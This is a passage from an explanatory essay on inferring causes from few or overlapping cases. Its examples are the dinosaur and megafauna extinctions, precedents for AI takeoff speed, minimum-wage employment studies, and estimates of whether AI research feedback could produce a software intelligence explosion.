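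Both camps also argue from other extinctions. Keller (2014) notes that four of the five big mass extinctions coincide with large, rapid eruptions. The dinosaurs' extinction is the only one known to coincide with both giant eruptions and an impact, according to Science News' *Dueling dates for a huge eruption reignite the debate over dinosaurs’ death*. On precedent alone, volcanoes look like the cause. But the blog essay points out that the magma of two earlier extinctions spread through limestone, shale and salt, and baked huge amounts of gas out of them. The largest Deccan eruptions came up through granite, which releases little gas, while the asteroid struck sulphur-rich rock. With only five cases, it is always possible to find some feature that sets the disputed one apart, although the type of rock is a good reason to treat this one differently.

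So a single case decided between most of the theories that people held in 1980, but researchers still can't tell from it how much each of two overlapping causes mattered. Currie (2019), in *Simplicity, one-shot hypotheses and paleobiological explanation*, thinks that insisting on a single cause can be useful even when it is wrong, because researchers who try to explain everything by an impact learn a lot about impacts.

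### Six continents are fewer than they look

The extinction of the large mammals offers several cases instead of one. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, most of the biggest land animals outside Africa died out, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and *Diprotodon*, a rhinoceros-sized relative of the wombat. Australia, North America and South America each lost roughly 70–90% of their genera of large mammals. Eurasia lost about a third, and Africa lost less. One theory is that people caused the extinctions, mainly by hunting, and another is that changes in climate around the end of the last ice age did. Many researchers think both were responsible.

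Paul Martin, who argued from the 1960s on that hunting caused the extinctions, pointed out that losses were heaviest where large animals had no experience of humans, and that similar animals had survived many earlier ice ages. But people were spreading through North America at about the time the climate warmed, cooled and warmed again, so both theories predict extinctions in the same few thousand years. Archaeologists have found good evidence of hunting for only a few of the roughly three dozen genera that disappeared there. In Australia, many of the extinctions came well before the coldest part of the ice age, which counts against the climate theory, but they are close to the 50,000-year limit of radiocarbon dating.

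The dates are also systematically biased. The youngest known fossil is almost certainly older than the last animal, and the oldest known campsite is almost certainly younger than the first arrival. Suppose the youngest fossil of some sloth is 13,500 years old and the oldest campsite in the region is 13,000 years old. People would seem to have arrived too late to cause the extinction. But if the sloths survived for 400 years after that fossil and people arrived 400 years before that campsite, the two overlapped for 300 years.

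Two good recent papers in *Nature Communications* point to different causes for the decline of large animals. In 2021, Mathew Stewart and colleagues analysed a very large collection of radiocarbon dates from North America, using a method that separates real population changes from uncertainty about the dates. They found no persistent relationship between human and large-animal populations, but the animals did decline when temperatures fell. In 2023, Juraj Bergman and colleagues estimated past population sizes from the genomes of 139 living species of large mammals. About 91% had declined, and the declines became general between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago on every landmass, which fits the spread of people better than it fits changes in climate.

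These results do not strictly contradict each other, because one concerns animals that vanished from a single continent and the other survivors worldwide. Failing to find a relationship in sparse dates is also fairly weak evidence that there was none, particularly if a few hunters could make a slow-breeding population collapse. Genomes give only a rough date for a decline.

Having several continents should help, but how much depends on how independent the cases are. Suppose the evidence from each of six landmasses favours the human explanation by 1.5 to 1. If the six cases are independent, the ratios multiply, and 1.5 to the sixth power is about 11. Someone who began at even odds would end up 92% confident in the human explanation. But the cases share many of their errors, because researchers date them by the same methods, with the same bias against early arrivals and late survivors, and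 compare them with the same records of global climate. If the six are worth only two independent cases, the combined ratio is 2.25 to 1, and the same person would end up 69% confident.

Cases don't have to share much to lose much of their value as evidence. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They count *n* cases with a correlation of ρ between them as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent cases. When ρ is 0.4, six cases count as two. An unlimited number of continents would count as only 2.5, and the ratio could never rise above about 2.8 to 1.

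A new case is therefore most useful when its likely errors differ from those of the earlier cases. Islands provide some cases of this kind. Ground sloths on the Caribbean islands outlived their mainland relatives by several thousand years and disappeared only after people arrived, long after the ice age had ended. New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of the first settlement around 1300, when the climate was not changing unusually. Defenders of the climate theory can correctly reply that small island populations are fragile, which lowers the ratio somewhat. The islands still considerably strengthen the human explanation of the global pattern, though how much the climate contributed on any one continent remains open to argument.

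### Choosing a precedent for takeoff

No AI takeoff has happened yet, so forecasters have no past cases to learn from, whereas volcanologists watching Vesuvius can learn from eruptions of other volcanoes. Forecasters also lack the kind of evidence historians use, because the present contains records of the past but none of the future. If a takeoff happens, investigators will have logs, emails and electricity bills to study afterwards.

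Forecasters therefore borrow cases from elsewhere, and human evolution is the one that most favours an abrupt takeoff. In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said that a lot happened at once with early humans, and that a critical part was that they began to expand their own food supply instead of living within the limits of the savanna. The corresponding forecast is that AI will have modest effects until it can expand its own resources, and enormous effects soon afterwards.

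The agricultural and industrial revolutions are harder to interpret. Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three eras: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew roughly a hundred times faster in each era than in the one before. Another step of that size would cut the doubling time of world output from today's 25 years to three months. Yet farming took thousands of years to spread, and industry took more than a century. A forecaster could therefore predict explosive growth based on the change in growth rates, or decades of warning based on the length of the transitions. There are only two transitions to extrapolate from, and they are not independent, because industry needed farms to feed its workers.

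Nuclear weapons suggest that one project could gain a decisive lead with little warning. Christiano considers them the limit of what is plausible, and thinks even they were less abrupt than the change Yudkowsky expects from AI. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of world spending on munitions. Christiano instead compares AI to almost all other technologies, such as early computers, cars, trains, solar panels and genome sequencing. These work poorly at first and become important as an industry grows around them, so he expects AI to have visible economic effects first.

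Each side suspects the other of choosing examples that suit its case. Yudkowsky said that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. Christiano replied that the smooth cases were not handpicked, since people had looked at every example they could find, and asked for an abrupt case other than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano answered that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and that by then there was already an aeroplane industry. This is reference class tennis again, because the history of aeroplanes can't show whether AI resembles them.

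Yudkowsky granted that nobody can accuse Christiano of handpicking world output as a measure. But output changes slowly because it is the sum of a great many things. Yudkowsky's comparison was an artificial bacterium that can copy itself, where having 95% of the necessary technology gives less than 10% of the effect.

Rob Bensinger, who took part in the same series of discussions, would rather set precedents aside. In his view, someone estimating what the first atomic bomb could do should have studied nuclear physics and ignored the first steam engine. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the bomb relied on entirely new physics, which was itself a reason to expect a jump, and that he saw nothing comparable in AI. This moves the argument from history to how AI works, where people can test at least some of the points in dispute.

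### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, tried to count precedents instead of choosing them. It searched 38 historical trends for discontinuities and measured each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. Ten events caused a large and robust jump, equal to more than a century of progress. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from long range in the First World War. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that people often call a breakthrough, is not among the ten.

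AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that produced jumps. It warned against treating this as a rate of about one in four, because it had gone looking for trends that might contain jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to survey technologies without this selection and still arrived at 24%. Shah thought the right starting figure for AI was much lower, perhaps 5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a jump would move someone who started at 24% to 49%, but someone who started at 5% to only 14%.

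The ten jumps also differ in kind. The Paris Gun sent its shells six times higher than anything people had launched before, but it had little military success. Engineers can often greatly improve one measure of a machine's performance if they neglect everything else that makes it useful, so a jump of that sort is weak evidence about takeoff. The transatlantic flight is more relevant because it involved a threshold. Early aeroplanes could not cross the ocean, so they did not appear in the record of crossing times, and the first one that could was much faster than any ship. If general intelligence has a similar threshold, AI could improve smoothly for years and still change suddenly in what it can do without people.

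Whether something counts as a jump can depend on what one measures. The first nuclear weapons increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty when he told Christiano that some graph must exist on which even nuclear weapons look like business as usual.

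The board game Go shows that the difficulty remains even when the records are good. By Christiano's account, Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a standard rating of playing strength. DeepMind's AlphaZero was then rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend, and at least two of those 11 years came from more hardware. In one conversation, Christiano raised his estimate of the lead from five or six years to about ten. Even ten years is well short of the 100 that AI Impacts required to count a jump as large, although many people remember the defeat of the best human Go players as one of the most sudden events in the history of AI.

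### The parts of a takeoff have precedents

Researchers can learn about something unique by studying features it shares with other cases. Currie's *Hot-Blooded Gluttons* describes how they did this with sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs. Nobody can measure a sauropod's body temperature, but its bones show that it grew from about 5 kg to about 50 tonnes in around 20 years. Living cold-blooded animals grow far more slowly, so sauropods were probably warm-blooded. If so, they must have eaten enormous amounts, and researchers fermented ferns and other living relatives of Jurassic plants in vats to test whether such plants could have sustained them.

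Christiano made the same kind of argument about AI in 2021. Researchers have no data points for the takeoff as a whole, but they have many for narrower questions. They can measure how well AI performs at many tasks, including making further AI progress without human help, and plot the results over time. They can also study how much algorithms improve for a given amount of research, which is the basis for estimates of r, and how much of the improvement depends on compute.

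Christiano proposed asking, of any given AI, how long it would take to improve itself to far beyond human level if left to do so. This turns some of the disagreement about precedents into a disagreement about how quickly that time shrinks as AI advances. Yudkowsky thought the answer at the decisive moment could be anything from two hours to two years. Christiano ruled out two hours, because an AI that could do it in two years would come first. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but thought it might not come more than two years before the faster one.

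Christiano roughly guessed that this time halves every year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings, so on that guess the faster AI would come about 13 years after the slower one, long after the slower one had finished. For the faster AI to appear within two years of the slower one, the time would have to halve about every 55 days. The two forecasts therefore differ by a factor of between six and seven in how fast this time falls, and many observations made well before a takeoff could be evidence about that rate.

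The extrapolation is the weak point, because no living land animal weighs anything like 50 tonnes, and a warm-blooded animal of that size may have trouble losing heat, unlike smaller ones. Measurements of AI research likewise come mostly from years when people did most of the work. Yudkowsky doubted that any such measure would capture the change that matters, and asked Christiano what measurement of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have captured the difference in kind that many people felt. If AI research has a threshold like the one in transatlantic flight, many observations from below it could fit a smooth curve and the forecast could still be wrong.

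## Why can more data fail to separate causes?

More data reduces sampling error, which arises because researchers see only some of the cases. Economists distinguish this from the problem of identification, which is whether anyone could work out a quantity even from unlimited data of the kind available. If no one could, more data of the same kind does not help. For example, if AI research has a threshold, ten times as many measurements from below it would be no more likely to reveal it.

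### A survey with missing answers

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the difference with missing data. Suppose 80% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and half of those say yes, which is 40% of everyone surveyed. The true share is 40% if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, and 60% if they all would have said yes. The true share is 0.5 × 0.8 + *x* × 0.2, where *x* is the fraction of nonrespondents who would have said yes. The survey provides no information about *x*, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

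With 1,000 people in the survey, chance could move each end of that range by about three points, so a careful pollster would report about 37% to 63%. With 100,000 people, the range would be about 39.7% to 60.3%. Surveying more people can't narrow the range beyond 40% to 60%, because every extra thousand people brings another 200 missing answers.

Pollsters usually still report 50%, by assuming that the people who didn't answer resemble the people who did. Assuming only that the two groups differ by at most ten points gives a range of 48% to 52%. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: the more a researcher assumes, the less reason others have to believe the result. People with very different views can agree on the range of 40% to 60%, but to agree on a single number they also have to agree on an assumption, which they can't get from the survey.

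Questions about causes always have missing data, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose half of a country's restaurants face a higher minimum wage, and 30% of the restaurants in each half cut staff. If all restaurants had faced the higher wage, between 15% and 65% would have cut staff, depending on what the unaffected half would have done. If none had faced it, the range would be the same. The higher wage might therefore have raised the share of restaurants cutting staff by as much as 50 points, or lowered it by as much as 50. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range of possible effects is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. Without assumptions, we can't tell from the data even whether the policy did harm or good.

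A randomised experiment solves this, because chance alone decides which outcomes are missing. Without an experiment, a different kind of data can sometimes narrow the range. In Manski's example, three doctors' records, each with some outcomes missing, put the survival rate for a treatment at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the three doctors have similar patients, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%, with the lower limit coming from the least precise records. But if the healthiest patients chose the third doctor, that range could be wrong.

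### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

Economists have argued for nearly a century about how the minimum wage affects jobs. In the textbook account, employers who compete for workers hire fewer of them when wages go up. But if employers have enough power to hold wages down, a higher minimum can make jobs easier to fill and workers less likely to quit, so employment need not fall. Theory allows either result, so the argument has been about measurement.

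On 1 April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while Pennsylvania's stayed at $4.25. For *Minimum Wages and Employment*, Card and Krueger (1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the increase and again seven to eight months after it. They counted each part-timer as half a worker, and found that average employment per restaurant rose from 20.4 to 21.0 in New Jersey and fell from 23.3 to 21.2 in Pennsylvania. Subtracting Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's, a method called difference-in-differences, gave New Jersey a relative gain of 2.76 workers per restaurant, or 13%.

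Most of that gain comes from the decline in Pennsylvania. It counts as an effect of the minimum wage only if New Jersey's restaurants would have shrunk as much as Pennsylvania's without the increase, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. In a good check on this assumption, Card and Krueger found that New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5 or more, and so hardly had to change their wages, also lost about two workers each. Sampling error was also a problem, since the 95% confidence interval ran from almost no gain to about 26%. Calling more restaurants would have narrowed the interval, but the comparison would still have covered only two states.

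In *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* (2000), first circulated in 1995, Neumark and Wascher used payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same four chains. For comparable restaurants, employment in New Jersey rose by 17.6% relative to Pennsylvania according to the survey, but fell by 4.6% according to the payroll records. Employment changes also varied three times as much in the survey as in the payroll records, which suggests that managers had given rather inaccurate figures over the phone.

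Card and Krueger (1998), in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, then used official payroll data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Fast-food employment had grown about as fast in New Jersey as in eastern Pennsylvania, or slightly faster. They traced the fall in the other payroll records to a few restaurants with a single owner, who had provided the original Pennsylvania data to a think tank. Trends also differed greatly between restaurants that reported weekly, fortnightly and monthly, and correcting for this removed the fall.

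They also had a new comparison. In 1996 a federal increase raised the minimum wage in Pennsylvania but not in New Jersey, where it was already higher, and Pennsylvania lost no jobs relative to New Jersey. A weaker economy in Pennsylvania throughout the period could have produced New Jersey's relative gain in 1992, but it should also have looked like a job loss in Pennsylvania in 1996. The 1996 increase therefore supported the parallel trends assumption more than any number of extra phone calls in 1992 could have.

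### California's $20 wage

In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour for workers at fast-food chains with at least 60 locations nationwide. This was one of the largest single increases in American history. Economists had much better data than in 1992, but they still disagree about how the increase affected jobs.

*Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, the Cato Institute's summary of a 2025 paper by Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer, reports an estimated loss of about 18,000 jobs. The revised paper, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), extends the estimates to two years. Dube (2026) found little or no loss in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*. In *Simply Can't Wait*, Pandit (2025) used mobile phone locations and found the largest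 loss.

The first two groups rely on the same two official sources. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) counts jobs from employers' reports, and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) link individual workers to their jobs.

| Estimate | Data | Comparison | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute summary, unadjusted | QCEW | Fast food in the rest of the US | −2.7% |
| The same, adjusted for California's earlier growth | QCEW | Fast food in the rest of the US | −3.2% |
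| The same, adjusted for other Californian industries | QCEW | Fast food in the rest of the US | −3.6% |
| Clemens and colleagues, after two years | QCEW and QWI | Estimated path without the increase | about −3.5% |
| Dube, conventional | QCEW | 20 states with a $7.25 minimum | −1.4% |
| Dube, reweighted | QCEW | The same states, mainly Idaho and Utah | −0.3% |
| Dube, 16 versions | QWI | The same 20 states | −0.6% to +1.7% |
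| Pandit | Mobile phones | Other restaurants and shops in the same counties | −8% |

Estimates from the official data depend most on how they allow for California's existing employment trend. Both sides try to correct for it, but their corrections move the estimate in opposite directions. California's fast-food employment had grown slightly faster than the rest of the country's in the two years before the law. Clemens and colleagues assume that it would have kept doing so, which makes the estimated loss larger. Dube's data start in 2015, and the preferred method gives the most weight to the states and quarters that best reproduce California's earlier trend, which makes the estimated loss smaller. Altiorem's *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, a summary of Dube's paper, gives the weights as 61% for Idaho, 22% for Utah and the rest for Pennsylvania, Texas and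 Georgia.

The choice of states seems to matter less. Clemens and colleagues found a slightly larger loss when they compared California only with states that had not changed their minimum wage. Dube also used only states at the federal minimum and found a smaller loss, so the difference must come mostly from the period and the weighting. The method chooses states for their similar history and ignores whether they are similar places, so it can use Idaho, oddly, as a stand-in for California. Nobody can observe California's fast-food industry in 2025 without the law, so no count of jobs can establish which history was the better guide.

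The two official sources also count workers differently. The QCEW includes everyone on the payroll during the pay period containing the 12th of the month. If one worker leaves during that period and another takes over, both count. Dube found that far fewer workers left their jobs after the increase, so the QCEW count could fall even if every position stayed filled.

This effect is real but can't be very large. The share of workers leaving fell by three to six percentage points a quarter, and a quarter contains six or seven fortnightly pay periods. Even if restaurants had replaced every leaver immediately, the count would have fallen by less than one percent. That could explain much of Dube's conventional estimate, but not a loss of 3.5%. Clemens and colleagues did find a smaller loss after one year in the QWI (1.5%) than in the QCEW (3%), but after two years the two sources gave matching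 estimates. Dube's QWI data ended in late 2024.

Pandit counted phones that stayed at a restaurant for more than four hours, assuming these mostly belonged to staff, and compared fast-food outlets with full-service restaurants and shops in the same Californian counties. This removes the effect of anything that affected a whole county equally. But it assumes that the law did not affect the other businesses, and according to the Cato Institute summary, full-service restaurants lost an estimated 1.55–2.75% of their jobs because of it. If so, Pandit's method understates fast-food job losses. If diners instead moved from fast-food outlets to full-service restaurants, which then hired more staff, it overstates them.

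Pandit's estimate uses more than three million weekly observations, so its 95% confidence interval runs only from about −6% to −10%. Every other estimate in the table lies outside that interval. The estimates can differ this much without contradiction because the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for error from the choice of comparison group.

Phone data don't always show a loss, either. *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study by the Berkeley economist Michael Reich that used records from the same phone-tracking company, along with job postings and payroll data. Reich found that weekly wages rose by 11% and employment did not fall. Labour makes up about 30% of a restaurant's costs, so Reich estimates that an 11% wage increase raises total costs by about 3%. Restaurants passed half of that on to customers, adding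 about six cents to the price of a $4 item.

### When everyone has the same data

Economists know that they disagree about Idaho, but many choices in an analysis are smaller, and researchers with the same data can reach different answers without knowing exactly why.

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, traced one such disagreement to its causes. They reworked two influential studies that had found little or no job loss from minimum wages, one by Cengiz, Dube and colleagues (2019) and the other by Dube and Lindner (2024). They used the same data sources and years, and still compared each state that raised its minimum wage with states that did not, over a few years. But they found that minimum wages reduced employment, especially in restaurants.

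One choice that made a difference was dividing jobs by population. The 2019 study, which covered 138 state minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016, measured employment as a share of a state's current population. Suppose a state has 1,000 people and 500 jobs before an increase, and 970 people and 490 jobs after it. The state has lost ten jobs, but the share of people with jobs has risen from 50% to 50.5%. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez therefore held population constant and found significant losses. This is the right choice if the minimum wage drove people away, but dividing by current population is better if they left because of house prices, since fewer people would have meant fewer jobs anyway. Choosing between the two denominators therefore requires knowing why people left, which the job figures don't show.

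The 2019 study also counted only jobs that paid between $4 below the new minimum and $5 above it. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez object that a restaurant that closes also dismisses its better-paid staff. The objection is fair, but counting all jobs brings in engineers and dentists, whose employment changes for many reasons unrelated to the minimum wage. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) adds that the losses are larger if every state counts equally than if California and New York count for more because of their size. Its rough reading of the new estimates is that a typical increase eliminates about 1% of jobs. It also mentions a concern that some of these states were already losing jobs before the increases.

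In a 2022 study, Nate Breznau and colleagues gave 73 research teams the same international survey data to see how much such choices matter. Each team tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams produced about 1,250 estimates, of which roughly 25% were negative and statistically significant, 17% were positive and significant, and 58% were indistinguishable from zero. About a quarter of the teams' conclusions supported the hypothesis, three fifths rejected it, and the rest held that the data could not test it. The researchers recorded each team's decisions, such as which countries and control variables to include, but these explained very little of the variation.

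Elliot Gould and colleagues (2025) did something similar in ecology with 174 teams and two datasets. Some analyses tested whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings. On average the answer was clearly yes, but individual estimates ranged from a large negative effect to none, and a few were significant in the opposite direction. Others tested whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the estimates were significant in one direction or the other, and a few were enormous. Other researchers reviewed the analyses and rated those with unusual results no worse than the rest.

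These experiments probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The questions were loose enough for teams to answer slightly different ones, and most of the effects in the immigration study were small, so a modest change could move an estimate across zero. The blue tit teams together still gave a clear answer. But the 73 immigration analyses share errors, as the extinctions on different continents did. Averaging them removes the quirks of individual teams but leaves any error in the survey and any false assumption that all the teams made.

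Researchers can choose an analysis before they see the data, which stops them from trying ten and reporting the one they like. *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes* (2026) followed a plan that was partly fixed in advance. It found that large minimum wage increases between 2011 and 2019 cut the working week by just under an hour for people with little experience and education, while small increases had no detectable effect. But fixing a plan in advance does not show that the comparison group is right, and a rival could commit in advance to a different one.

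### Have better methods narrowed the question?

Many economists would think this too pessimistic. In 2010, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke described the spread of difference-in-differences and similar designs as a "credibility revolution". Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez quote Dube and Lindner as claiming considerable progress on the minimum wage and concluding that its effects on employment are very modest.

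The range of estimates has narrowed. In the 1990s, two datasets on the same 19% increase gave estimates 22 percentage points apart. For California's 25% increase, the table's estimates from official data range from −3.6% to +1.7%, a gap of about five points. The two sides also agree that fast-food workers as a group earned more. If wages rose by 8% and jobs fell by 3.5%, total pay still rose by about 4%. On Dube's preferred figures, it rose by nearly 7%. Both sides' evidence contradicts the prediction that the law would eliminate a tenth of the industry's jobs.

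Much of the narrowing, though, came from replacing phone interviews and one owner's records with complete payroll data, which addressed sampling and measurement error. The dispute over comparison groups has been much harder to resolve. Since 2010, Dube and Reich have compared counties on either side of a state border and detected no restaurant job losses. Dube, Reich and colleagues (2024) report in *Restaurant Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities* that Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez prefer to compare within commuting areas that cross state lines, using another dataset, and do find losses. Both sides have improved their methods for more than a decade, but they still disagree about whether minimum wages reduce restaurant employment.

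Manski also objects that researchers often get a precise answer by changing the question. Even when its assumption holds, difference-in-differences gives the average effect only in the places where the policy changed, while a legislator elsewhere wants to know the effect in their own. Manski compares this to the drunk who searches for a key under a lamppost because the light is better there. The criticism has some force for California, whose $20 was about 77% of the state's median hourly wage. Earlier state increases had reached 42–62%, so estimates from them were not a safe guide. But extrapolation can sometimes be tested, one case at a time. Economists later studied California, and Dube's result was close to the typical one for the earlier increases.

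Better designs have therefore reduced this dispute to a few percent of jobs without settling whether the effect is zero. Manski's bounds alone would not have narrowed it that far, and researchers can sometimes rule out confounding entirely, as they eventually did for smoking and lung cancer. Economists studying the minimum wage could compare fifty states that changed their laws at different times. A national minimum wage applies everywhere at once, so researchers have to compare regions where it affects many workers with regions where it affects few. *Does regional variation in wage levels identify the effects of a national minimum wage?* (2023) found significant discrepancies between the published estimates for Brazil. The takeoff dispute is closer to the Brazilian case, because every leading AI company uses AI, leaving none without it to serve as a comparison.

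## Can the causes of AI progress be told apart?

AI companies have improved their software quickly while hiring many more researchers and buying far more chips. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of researchers would multiply, most of them AI systems, while the number of chips stayed about the same. Whether one can happen therefore depends on how much of past progress came from research labour and how much from compute.

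### Why the threshold is r = 1

Most estimates start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how little compute it takes to train a model to a given standard, and let *R* be the research input. Leaving out a constant, the model is:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when research increases, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

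Suppose research input doubles and then stays at the new level. Progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2^λ. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress slows, and it returns to its old rate once software quality has doubled r = λ/β times.

If AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving at a constant rate, which may be fast but is not an explosion.

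To convert better software into more researchers, modellers usually have to assume that an AI trained with twice the effective compute does the work of two. They wouldn't need this assumption if *A* measured the compute needed to run an AI, since halving that compute doubles the number of copies that can run. But most estimates use the compute needed to train an AI, and an improvement there more naturally produces a smarter AI than a second copy. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably not matter much. Accounting properly for a smarter AI could raise or lower r, because a small gain in intelligence may help as much as many extra researchers, but intelligence has also probably grown more slowly than effective compute.

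### Staff or chips?

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for OpenAI in the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They put the continuous growth rates at 1.1 a year for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. These rates multiply software efficiency by 3.0 each year, compute by 3.7 and staff by 2.3.

If software improves at a steady rate, research input must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. In that case, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research input. Ho and Whitfill combined compute and staff by weighting each by its share of research spending, which is the right weight if the company spends efficiently. They guessed that compute's share was between 0.59 and 0.75, and used 0.67. Research input then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, so r = 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96.

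An r of 0.96 is just below the threshold, but that value applies when both research inputs, compute and labour, can grow. If compute is fixed and only labour can grow, the relevant figure is labour's share of r, 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32, and the feedback loop would fade quickly.

The growth rates can't tell us what the weights should be. Let *a* be the number of software doublings that follow from one doubling of staff, and *b* the number that follow from one doubling of compute. All we know from the growth rates is that 0.85*a* + 1.3*b* = 1.1. This is one equation with two unknowns, and it fits any of these histories:

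| Share of software progress due to more staff | Software doublings per doubling of staff | If AI does the research and compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No feedback |
| 24% (the spending shares) | 0.32 | Progress fades |
| 77% | 1.0 | Progress stays steady |
| All | 1.29 | Progress accelerates |

Given these growth rates, an explosion with fixed compute requires that more than 77% of past software progress came from having more people. Spending shares suggest the figure is 24%, but they only reflect what OpenAI thought its inputs were worth when people did the research. If staff and compute kept growing at the same two rates, more years of records would not help, because every year would give the same equation. This is a failure of identification, like the survey with missing answers.

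The growth rate of software is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold growth a year, with the lowest for small models. At 10-fold growth, Ho and Whitfill's formula gives an r of 2.0 with compute growing and 0.66 with compute fixed. An explosion would then be possible even if more staff accounted for only 37% of past progress.

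### What happens if we count papers instead?

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using the number of published papers as the research input. This gave central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields. The estimate was 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, had the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

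These estimates are for research input as a whole, including compute, so they are weaker evidence for an explosion than they seem. Ho and Whitfill note that if compute is fixed and counts for two thirds of the input, all the central values should be divided by three, which puts them all below 1. Only the very top of the interval for language models would stay above 1.

The two methods also differ in what they count as research. Counting OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out work done elsewhere, even though OpenAI's researchers read other people's papers. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a kind of shortcut between layers that came largely from computer vision. But adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of work that had nothing to do with language models.

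Counting outside research would probably raise the estimate of r for OpenAI, because universities have added staff and chips more slowly than AI companies have. If the relevant research input grew at 0.9 a year instead of 1.15, r would be 1.22 instead of 0.96. The choice of how much outside work to include can therefore move r across the threshold. One could object that outside ideas often fail at the scale of the largest models, which would make OpenAI's own inputs the better measure.

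Whichever input they use, researchers have only an average growth rate for software in these fields, so they have to assume that the rate was constant. They can estimate the ratio λ/β from a constant rate, but not the two exponents separately. Ho and Whitfill admit that their separate exponents are unrealistic, since λ comes out above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. They hope the ratio is still about right.

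The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on the separate exponents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculates that speed from the paper counts. Averaging across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

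If both exponents were half as large, r would still be 1.39, and they would fit steady past growth just as well. But progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. Both calculations leave out any limit from compute, which Chan and colleagues treat as a separate question.

### Can researchers replace compute?

A company with a million AI researchers and no new chips might get by with fewer experiments if the researchers chose them better. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another when prices change. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a large enough increase in one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce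 one eventually limits output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion with fixed compute:

- If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion needs only r above 1.
- If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of r counts, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction.
- If it is below 1, an explosion happens only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could already produce one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

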